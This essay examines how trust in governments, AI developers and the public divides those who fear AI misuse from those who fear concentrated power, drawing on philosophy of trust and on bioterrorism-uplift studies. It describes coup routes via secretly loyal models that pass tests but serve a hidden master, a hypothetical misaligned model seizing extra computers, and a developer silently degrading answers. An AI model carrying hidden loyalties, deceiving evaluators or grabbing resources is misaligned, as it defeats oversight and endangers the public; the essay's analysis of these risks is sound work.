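# Trust in governments and AI developers, and the split between fear of misuse and fear of concentrated power

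## The two fears and what it means to trust someone with AI

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers matters most. Some are most afraid of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Others are most afraid of concentrated power, in which a few people, a company or a state could gain so much power through AI that others can no longer check them. The disagreement matters for policy because the obvious remedy for either danger tends to worsen the other. For example, limiting the strongest systems to a few people or organizations makes it harder for a terrorist to get one, but it also gives those few a tool that nobody else can match.

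Misalignment is a separate danger, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might train a model that finds software flaws better than any human expert. A gang that used the model to shut down hospitals and demand a ransom would be misusing it. A ruling party that used it to read its opponents' messages, and so made itself impossible to vote out, would be concentrating power. The model would be misaligned if it broke into computers that nobody asked it to touch because extra computing power helped with its task. The categories overlap, since a ruler who uses AI against opponents is also deliberately doing harm with it. But in arguments about access, "misuse" mostly refers to what criminals, terrorists and other members of the public might do, and "power concentration" to what people who already run a company or a state might do.

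A person's alignment views are their beliefs about how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend, and how likely failure is. Much of the public argument about AI is about these views. Another argument is about access, mainly to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Training a model produces a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, and whoever has the weights has the model. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests, which they can log or refuse. Wide access is the policy of spreading strong AI to many independent users and developers, often through open weights. Restricted access is the policy of letting a gatekeeper, either a company or a government, decide who may use the strongest AI and for what. The risk that matters in each case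 is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. It is small if something equally capable is already free to download.

Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), describe two camps that have formed around these policies. One thinks frontier models are unsafe in the hands of bad actors and wants tight control over who can use or build them. The other regards the safety concerns as "fearmongering", sincere or not, and sees the consolidation of power in a few companies as the greatest existential risk. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both worries legitimate, but note that nobody has a way to enforce safeguards on open weights after a broad release, so a mistaken release is hard to reverse. They are puzzled that people with the same goals, including democratic accountability and the avoidance of catastrophe, reach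 such different conclusions.

### The thesis, and what would make it true

One proposed explanation for the split is that two people with the same alignment views can rank misuse and power concentration in opposite orders because one distrusts gatekeepers and the other distrusts the public. Rob Wiblin suggested something close to this when he interviewed Vitalik Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization.

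Taken literally, the thesis is only about what can happen, so a single pair of such people would prove it. The more interesting claim is that the disagreement comes largely from whom people trust, which requires trust to be the crux for a large share of those involved.

A crux is a belief that, if a person changed it, would also change their conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, built a method for handling disagreements around this idea. Two people who disagree about A look for a statement B such that both agree A is true if B is true and false if B is false. CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone knows whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what A depends on and can look at the evidence.

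Many beliefs that go along with a disagreement fail this test. Consider a woman who opposes open weights for frontier models because she fears bioterrorism, and who also thinks alignment is very hard. A breakthrough then convinces her that alignment is easy and that models will reliably do what their users want. She has no reason to change her mind about open weights, because her position never depended on her pessimism about alignment. She may even oppose them more firmly, since a model that reliably obeys its user will also obey a terrorist.

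Such pairings are common because people pick up opinions together, from the same friends and writers. If 80 of 100 supporters of restricted access thought alignment was hard, and only 30 of 100 supporters of wide access did, an observer might conclude from the strong correlation that alignment views drive the dispute. Yet it could still be true that none of the 200 would change sides after changing their mind about alignment. A belief can also be someone's crux without explaining a disagreement. The woman might drop her opposition if she stopped believing that models will soon be able to help build weapons, but if her opponent believes it too, it cannot be what divides them. A belief explains a disagreement only if the parties differ on it and changing it would move at least one of them.

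Researchers can test for this by asking people for conditional forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. The study's replication package, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's forecasts conditional on the candidate cruxes. If someone puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent whether or not B is true, B is not a crux for them. If they put it at 30 percent if B is true and 2 percent if B is false, B is a large one. Being a crux is then a matter of degree, which probably fits real opinions better than CFAR's strict if-then. The study was about how large the risk is, and a similar study of access would have to ask which policy a person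 would favor if a given gatekeeper turned out to be honest, or corrupt.

For some people, views on alignment surely are the crux. Anyone who expects capable models to escape human control, whoever runs them, has a reason to want very few people building them, and would lose that reason if alignment turned out to be easy. The modest thesis allows for such people, but if there are too many of them, trust does not explain most of the disagreement.

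### What trust consists of

Philosophers mostly treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, whereas in everyday speech a person trusts the government or does not. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a neighbor you would trust to water a plant but not to look after your daughter. According to the article, most philosophers take the three-part form as basic and derive general trust in a person from it, though a minority object that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind.

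With AI, it matters a good deal what someone is being trusted to do. It might be to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, to keep the weights away from thieves, never to use the model against political opponents, or to decide fairly which firms may buy access. A person can trust a government or developer to do one of these and not another. Asawa and Gonzalez, for example, accept that frontier developers can best see what their models are capable of, but call it naive to take the same developers' policy proposals at face value, because regulation in the name of safety can also keep out competitors.

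Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which did much to shape the modern philosophical discussion, defines trust, to a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". More fully, A lets B, who can be a person, a firm or a nation, take care of something A values and leaves B some discretion over how. This discretion makes trust useful because A could not give instructions for every case, but it also creates a special danger, since B can abuse it and pass the abuse off as an honest judgment call. A gatekeeper who turns down an applicant on safety grounds has this kind of discretion, and outsiders can rarely tell whether safety was the reason.

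Confidence in B can rest on B's motives, B's competence or constraints on what B can do. For Baier, trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it means counting on their goodwill. But her own examples show that goodwill is not enough. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better means well, but nobody trusted her to do that. A developer whose task is to keep weapons knowledge from the public could similarly be overstepping, even with the best intentions, if it also decides which political opinions its model may help people express.

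Russell Hardin, a political theorist, thought self-interest could play the role in trust that Baier gave to goodwill. He wrote in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, that I trust you because you value continuing our relationship and therefore "encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This fits institutions rather well, because a company wants its customers back next year and a party wants their votes. This reason for trust weakens as an institution needs the people who trust it less, so a developer that earns nearly all its money from one government has less reason to care what everyone else wants.

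Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, objects to Hardin with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys fantasizing about them. He may be perfectly reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew. Becker, another critic, held that trust of Hardin's calculating kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power, a claim that Henry Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, considers a large oversimplification. McLeod's example matters for the question of access because the employer's motive may greatly affect his behavior once circumstances change, even if it makes no difference before then. A gatekeeper with a frontier model would have powers it lacked while building its record of good behavior.

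Philosophers pay less attention to competence, but they don't leave it out. One of McLeod's conditions for trust is that A can rely on B's ability in at least the matter at hand. Distrust can rest on doubts about ability alone. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, whom McLeod cites, pointed out that one can distrust a man for his carelessness without suspecting him of ill will.

Whether trust is compatible with constraints is disputed. According to McLeod, past a certain point, the more A monitors B and restricts what B can do, the less A trusts B. Baier gives the example of shoppers who, after someone has poisoned food on the shelves, rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. She describes this as what people do once they have ceased to trust. Political theorists tell the history of free government in a similar way. Mark Warren's *Introduction* to a volume on democracy and trust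 recounts that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of traditional political and clerical authority, and that more democracy has meant more oversight and less trust. Hardin's *Liberal distrust* (2002) traces the form of the American constitution, whose main purpose was to restrict government, to hostility toward the state's intrusions in economic life. On this strict usage, someone who would accept a government gatekeeper only if it were subject to courts, audits and elections does not trust the government at all.

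Others use the word more loosely. Under Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, which *The practice of trust* quotes, we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to act in a way that helps us, or at least does not hurt us, that we would consider cooperating with him. Why he is likely to act that way does not matter. This broader meaning fits the dispute over AI best, because a citizen who would trust her government with a frontier model usually has its judges and elections in mind as well as the character of its ministers. But constraints still require trust, since a citizen who relies on an auditor to keep a developer honest has to trust the auditor.

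Distrust is more than the absence of trust. As McLeod explains, it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone, whereas a person who distrusts someone will normally try to avoid depending on them. That is hardly possible once strong AI exists, because everyone depends either on the gatekeeper who controls it or, if the weights are public, on everyone who downloads them. A person who distrusts both still has to decide which of them to depend on, unless nobody builds strong AI at all. The two people in the thesis therefore don't need to think well of anyone, only to disagree about who is worse.

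### Leaders, successors and the worst member of the public

Townley and Garfield observe in *Public Trust* (2013) that people trust or distrust both institutions and the individuals who fill their roles. These are different judgments, because individuals leave while the institution keeps its powers. Trusting an institution with something lasting therefore means judging both its present leaders and their unknown successors. Those successors do not inherit their predecessors' motives, but they may inherit the same constraints if they leave them in place.

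Trusting the public is different because there are so many people and no one speaks for them. Baier notes how readily people trust strangers, for instance by falling asleep on a train. The sleeper can reasonably go by what most passengers are like, since only the few people in the carriage can do any harm. But someone who poisons food on a shop's shelves can hurt customers he never meets, however good the other shoppers are. Trusting everyone with a tool that allows this kind of harm is a judgment about the worst members of the public. Everyone else's character matters only to the extent that they can use the same tool for defense.

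A developer can have excellent intentions and poor security. Its staff may want to keep their model from terrorists and refuse to help any politician spy on rivals, but a foreign intelligence service could still copy the weights without their noticing. Someone who asks only whether the developer means well will say yes and support restricted access. Someone who asks whether it can keep the weights safe will say no, though both have judged the staff correctly. Theft would also make the two fears harder to separate, because a criminal gang would probably misuse the model, while a state might use it to gain power over its own citizens or its neighbors. In both cases the thief would have access to the model and the public would not. People judging this risk need evidence about the developer's security, since even a sincere pledge doesn't show that the weights are safe.

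A government that its supporters trust may lose the next election to a party they distrust. Their trust can be misplaced even if the government's motives and competence are excellent, because a decision to make the government a gatekeeper outlasts the government that makes it. If a voter gives the distrusted party a 40 percent chance at each of the next three elections, and treats them as independent, the chance that it wins at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Elections are one of the constraints that made her comfortable with a government gatekeeper, but an election could also give people she fears control of the model. She can answer that the other party would face courts and a later election too. That is a good answer if she expects those limits to hold against a government with such a model, but then her confidence depends on the limits and hardly at all on the leaders she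 likes.

In the last case, one member of the public in ten million is dangerous, in the sense of wanting to kill a great many people. Even at that low rate, a world of eight billion has 800 such people, and wide access would put the model within reach of any of them who had the equipment to run it. Punishment may not deter those who expect to die, and if the weights are open, no developer can refuse their requests. People want gatekeepers to be competent, but they have been relying on these 800 to lack skill, and a model that can teach microbiology might supply it. So a person can think well of nearly everyone and still distrust the public with such a model. Two people might even agree on the figure of 800 but disagree about the marginal risk, meaning how many of the 800 a model would make capable of an attack they could not otherwise carry out. They would then seem to disagree about how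 far to trust the public, even though they don't.

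## The argument from distrust of those in charge to wide access

Most of those who fear concentrated power above all want strong AI to be in many hands. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Gatekeepers may abuse their position, or lose it to someone who will.
2. AI removes an old check on rulers, who have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse.
3. Restricted access widens the gap in power between gatekeepers and everyone else.
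4. Wide access narrows that gap.
5. An unchecked gatekeeper could do harm as grave as the worst misuse, and as hard to undo.

Only the first premise is about trust in the ordinary sense. The others are claims about technology and politics, so someone who distrusts every company and government could still reject the conclusion by denying one of them.

### Gatekeepers and the people who replace them

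Jeremy Howard set out much of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), when GPT-4 was the strongest model. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator that might license companies to release or even develop them. He wrote that a board with the final say over who may build such technology would potentially be the most powerful group in the world.

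He expected the gatekeeper's position to attract bad people later, though he did not assume that the board's first members would be bad or that the people then running AI companies were. Anyone who craves power and can't get a model's weights has a reason to seek a job at a company that has them, or in the government department that decides who else may have them. The founders' characters are therefore a weaker guide to who will eventually hold the position when it is worth more.

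Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, bases his argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) on a policy under which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Konwinski thinks many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but he was most bothered by their assumption that the decision was theirs to make. The policy is a good example of the discretion Baier worried about, since a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether the company had deliberately made it worse. But Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, which counts against the argument a little because it shows that the ordinary checks on a gatekeeper still had some force.

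A gatekeeper can also go too far in responding to a real danger. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, writes in *All Watched Over* (2026) that there were many Soviet spies during the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. He thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. If he is right, showing that misuse is a serious danger does not guarantee that a gatekeeper's powers will stay in proportion to it.

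Almost everyone accepts that gatekeepers may behave badly. People differ about how likely it is, and about whether anyone could still stop them.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet government put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within days, in part because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, where crowds had gathered to defend it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, that advanced AI could make such refusals irrelevant. They say a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, even in an established democracy, and they describe three ways this could happen.

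One way a leader could use AI to seize power is to replace the people who might refuse to help him. A head of state could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems trained to obey him alone, and would then need no human supporters. Each step toward this might look reasonable at the time. An army adopts autonomous drones because its rivals have them, then lets AI take over planning because human officers are too slow. Its commanders want these systems to follow orders. Unless someone has also trained them to refuse illegal orders, only the leader's own restraint would prevent a coup.

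Another is to build in a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in every test but serve him when it matters. Military robots running this model might pass the army's security checks and carry out a coup after deployment. Companies increasingly use AI to build its successors, so a secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to the next one. The plotter would not need to control the whole army, since Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

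The remaining mechanism is exclusive access, in which only a few people in a company or a government can use an AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of brilliant advisers, none of whom would leak the plan or resign over it. They could use it to gain power gradually, perhaps legally at first, until nobody could stop them.

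Existing technology already weakens this check a little. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who took part, and send someone to their doors days or months later. The state avoids a confrontation at the protest, where the police might hesitate, and needs fewer informers. But it still needs officers to make the arrests and guards to run the prisons. Removing the check altogether would require AI and robots that can do nearly all of a state's work, including the physical work, so the premise is mostly a forecast.

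The fear of concentrated power is also a forecast, and it assumes some success at alignment. AI soldiers are useful to a dictator only if they reliably do what he wants, and a secret loyalty is useful only if training can instill it precisely. Someone who comes to believe that alignment is easy should therefore worry less about AI escaping human control and more about coups.

### What restricted access adds

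A company that sells access to a model keeps the model itself, and Howard thought this would matter enormously if AI became very powerful. Insiders can retrain the model, study its internal workings and use it without restrictions, while customers get only what he called a small window into it. Better AI also helps to build better AI, so insiders can improve their models faster than anyone else, and the gap keeps widening. He predicted a world of "haves" and "have-nots", and expected the haves to include more than the companies a regulator had approved. Thieves can copy a model's weights, so organized criminals and foreign governments might get the strongest AI while most law-abiding people went without. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses and to protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

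Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of the white paper, replied that licensing can be justified even though it tends to centralize power. He had written about the danger of excessively centralized AI before, and he agreed in retrospect that the white paper should have covered it more fully. He shares Howard's presumption in favor of open release but thinks there have to be exceptions. In a public seminar, he and his co-authors asked Howard whether he would still want to release an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe considers this a reasonable opinion but an incomplete answer, because it doesn't address what the right policy would be if Howard were wrong.

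The exchange fits poorly with the thesis that trust explains most of the disagreement. O'Keefe asked how much damage one user could do with a model, and he never claimed that a licensing board would be especially trustworthy. Howard did express trust in the public, writing that most people would use open models to create and protect, but most people's decency would not help much if a model were like a bomb. So their main disagreement may well have been over a technical forecast of what AI will make possible.

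By 2026 the gap that Howard predicted could be measured in money. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski, who adds that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the systems built on them. Researchers who want to work at the frontier must join one of a few companies or ask its permission. He proposes a research commons, an institution outside those companies with state-of-the-art models and enough computing power for scientists to do frontier work in the open. He compares it to the internet, whose designers chose protocols that anyone could build on without asking a telephone company. He also argues that openness would make AI safer, citing aviation and medicine, which improved because outsiders could find and point out mistakes.

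Much of this gap comes from the cost of training and would exist even if no government or company restricted access for safety. A company that controls access can still sell the same service to everyone, which makes opposition parties and local newspapers more capable too, though the company keeps an advantage over them. How much restricted access widens the gap therefore depends on what people may still do with the service.

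Even a generous AI service poses a privacy risk that wide access could avoid. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who trains activists at the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in a country such as Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to help. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where the company can read them, her government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. Gladstein adds that such services usually require a credit card from a reputable bank, which billions of people lack. A model running on her own laptop avoids both problems.

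An activist might well think that the company means her no harm and still be unable to trust it, because a company that wants to keep operating in her country has to answer to the government there. Gladstein's argument is therefore strong even for people who admire the developers. It fits current technology less well, since he concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

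### How bad it could get, and for how long

A terrorist with an engineered virus might kill millions of people within months. Someone who considers concentrated power equally dangerous has to believe that a ruler would either do comparable harm or stay in power for a very long time. Twentieth-century dictators did comparable harm, killing tens of millions of their own subjects. Buterin emphasized how long such rule could last, warning that if people put all the power into one organization, there may be no escape from it.

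Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, his allies desert him, his subjects revolt or a foreign army defeats him. AI could make each of these less likely to end the regime. Systems trained to obey the ruler would not desert him, and could go on serving whichever heir he named. Dictatorships could therefore last much longer. If a dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of ending within about 34 years. If AI lowers the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, that period grows to about 690 years. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

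Even if we knew the estimate, people would disagree about how to use it. Some would prefer almost any tyranny to a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, because people living under a tyranny can hope for something better. Others would consider a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. Two people who trusted the same institutions could still disagree about this because their values differ.

The two sides are more evenly matched on reversibility. Nobody can recall weights after a release, whereas a government could in principle relax its restrictions at any time. Howard doubted that it would, because a bad policy that makes some people rich or powerful also gives them the means to defend it. He cited leaded gasoline, which stayed in use until legislators acted, even though less harmful ways to stop engines from knocking were possible. But legislators did eventually get rid of leaded gasoline,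 and nobody can promise to get rid of a file that a million people have copied. Restricted access would be equally hard to undo only if its beneficiaries became so powerful that legislators could no longer act against them, and whether they would is the question the argument started with.

### Whether wide access narrows the gap

The best-developed argument from distrust of those in charge to wide access comes from Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he describes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than attack others, and that spread power instead of concentrating it in a small elite. Open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air are examples. They are appealing because they protect people from an attacker without giving anyone authority over those people.

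In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied this idea to a well-known forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the forecast, one American company's AI gets so far ahead that humanity's survival depends on whether it is aligned. In the bad ending, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the forecasters gave the leader almost magical technology while everyone else's defenses stayed the same. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He suggested that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop any existing airborne disease from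 spreading. He thought defense was hopeless only when one actor gets far ahead, so technology has to spread widely enough to keep a balance.

This gives only limited support to open weights. Buterin would still like to slow down the most advanced AI, and he rejects the idea that openness makes it good to advance the frontier. His argument also requires the second-strongest AI to be close behind the strongest and on the defenders' side, so giving ordinary people access to a much weaker one would not be enough.

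Computing power is the most obvious obstacle. Barak contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, when hobbyists who resented IBM's giant machines started the personal computer revolution by building small, cheap ones. AI has moved toward larger systems, because developers make models more capable by using more chips, data and electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded research commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Someone who downloads the weights of a very large model may have to rent a computer from one of these five companies to run it, and would then depend on an outside company, which Gladstein's dissident was trying to avoid.

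Supporters of wide access have two reasonable replies. The first is that ownership is divided among a few competing companies, so no single company has control. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although their share may grow. The second is that most people never need to train a model from scratch. An essay published around 2024 by Chatham House, a London policy institute, conceded that creating new models was prohibitively expensive but pointed out that adapting an existing one often costs far less. If somebody pays to train a model and releases it, everyone else can build on it.

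So far, open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. From January to May 2026, the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI safety institute found a gap of four to seven months in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A half-year lag is small compared with having no access at all. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders have been able to test, so they miss any advantage a developer gets from a model it keeps to itself.

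A constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in power. If capability, measured by how much useful work a model can do, doubles every year, a group six months behind faces an opponent whose model is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI speeds up its own development until capability doubles every three months, the same lag means a factor of 4. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 64.

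Buterin himself raised a version of this problem in his 80,000 Hours interview, while discussing what he calls "polytheistic" AI, a world in which every country, company and perhaps person has a powerful AI, so that none can take over. He said ordinary political theory recommends this, but superintelligent AI could make it very unstable. The ratios between AIs stay constant if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. In the worst case, one developer finds a sudden improvement, such as a way to get a hundred times more from its computers, and uses it to find the next ones before anyone else can react.

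People who take this scenario seriously disagree about how much advantage a lead gives. Kokotajlo, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), thought that a six-month lead would probably be too long, since the stronger AI might devise a strategy that the defenders had not thought of, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Davidson, of the coups report, answered in the same discussion that six months seems fine, because building robots, factories and other physical infrastructure takes years. They were talking about a misaligned AI, but a person in charge of the leading AI would face the same delays. Davidson's argument is more persuasive for coups that depend on building new armies than for those in which a leader uses AI to hack an existing army's systems or manipulate an election, since neither of these requires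 new factories.

Authoritarian states can also download the open models that Gladstein writes no one can stop a person from downloading. This probably makes little difference for China, because Chinese companies build leading open models themselves. A poorer dictatorship with no AI industry has more to gain. If its interior ministry can afford to run 100,000 copies of a model to read messages and draw up lists of suspects, while the opposition can afford to run only 100, the ministry gets a thousand times as much labor from the same model. The opposition may still prefer this to having no AI, particularly if the government could buy similar software from abroad anyway. In that case, the release adds little risk and gives activists something they could not get elsewhere.

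Wide access also works better against some of the three routes to a coup than others. It works best against exclusive access, because it gives rivals the same capabilities. It might help expose a secret loyalty, if outsiders can inspect the same model that the army uses and the loyalty is not too well hidden. But it does almost nothing about a ruler who has replaced his soldiers with obedient machines. Even if the dissident uses her laptop to bring a hundred thousand people into the square, there will be no soldiers there who might refuse to fire on them.

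The claim that wide access narrows the gap is therefore the weakest of the five premises. It is probably true of the gap between the public and AI companies as long as someone keeps releasing models close to the frontier, but it may be false of the gap between the public and its government, which can run the same models on far more computers. A stronger argument would be for several independent developers and governments to have comparable AI, so that each could resist the others. Davidson and his co-authors recommend something like this when they call for AI companies to share their strongest systems with multiple parties. That would be a large change from a single gatekeeper, but it would not require giving the strongest models to the whole public.

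## The argument from distrust of the public to restricted access

Most of those who fear misuse above all want a gatekeeper to decide who may use the strongest AI. Their case also needs five premises:

1. Any large population contains a few people who would cause mass harm if they could.
2. AI lowers the skill and money they need.
3. For some harms, defense cannot keep up with attack.
4. Nobody can recall released weights, and users can remove a released model's safeguards.
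5. Courts, laws and other checks can restrain gatekeepers well enough to make their control the lesser danger.

The argument for restricting access does not require alignment to be hard. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, begins his discussion of misuse by asking readers to suppose that developers have already solved alignment and that AI does what people want. He worries about what happens when the person giving the instructions wants to kill many others.

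### If anyone could build a nuclear bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one.

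Bostrom imagines a world in which people could make nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard might have persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, but students shut out of their departments would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The authorities could have confiscated glass and batteries, but plenty would have remained in circulation. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and governments enforce the ban with paid informers, raids on homes and executions on the spot.

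Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, and there is no reliable mechanism for solving global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

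The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same five people could spend that year making a virus that kills billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the mix of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He sees little promise in the first two. He concludes that a general ability to survive technologies that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. He adds that he does not know whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and that his argument alone cannot settle whether more surveillance or a stronger world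 order would be good. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), was skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and emphasized the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

Restricted access to AI looks mild by comparison. Glass is everywhere, whereas a new frontier model exists only on one company's computers, so a government can guard the model and leave people's homes alone. Supporters can present restricted access as a way to avoid mass surveillance, which might be one of the few options left once a very dangerous model was public. But the reasoning has no obvious stopping point. The gatekeeper has a reason to read approved users' requests if those users might be dangerous too, and the police have a reason to inspect laptops once models that fit on them become dangerous. How far someone would follow this reasoning probably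 depends on how much they trust the people who would do the inspecting.

### Why attacks have been so rare

Amodei thinks people have been safe partly because the motive for mass murder and the ability to commit it seldom occur together. Someone able to start a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, was an exception. The typical person who wants to kill strangers lacks the discipline to become a virologist. Amodei fears that AI could guide such a person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support guides a customer who knows nothing about computers.

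The obvious objection is that no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, Luca Righetti collects reasons to think few have wanted to. Many terrorists seek attention for a cause and do not try to kill as many people as possible. Bombs are much easier to make, and an epidemic could kill the terrorists' own supporters.

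The historical record would look much the same whether potential attackers lacked the wish or the skill, and AI mainly changes the skill. Some did have the wish. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to obtain biological weapons. But Righetti notes that al-Qaeda directed its scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person, which suggests that even very violent groups may have limits. The public record may also be incomplete. It contains about one American incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some of the specialists Righetti consulted believed that more than ten people a year intended such attacks.

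Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that the unskilled and often disturbed people AI would help most may lack the patience for a project that takes months, or may prefer a kind of violence that suits their fantasies. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as AI makes one widely possible. But he calls this flimsy protection, because motives can change and a single attack could kill millions.

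### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

Someone planning an attack already has textbooks, search engines and instructional videos, so a model's marginal risk depends on what it adds to these. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to teach themselves skills needed to produce a virus, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Of these, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers about biology.

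Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models did seem to help people get started, since at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help. So few people finished the core tasks that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

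Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial is consistent with a doubling but makes a tripling look unlikely, though the tasks may not have been comparable.

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gain is probably smaller in the laboratory largely because the work there requires skills that are easier to see than to read about. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. These skills could become less of a barrier if AI gets better at demonstrating techniques or if machines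 take over more of the laboratory work.

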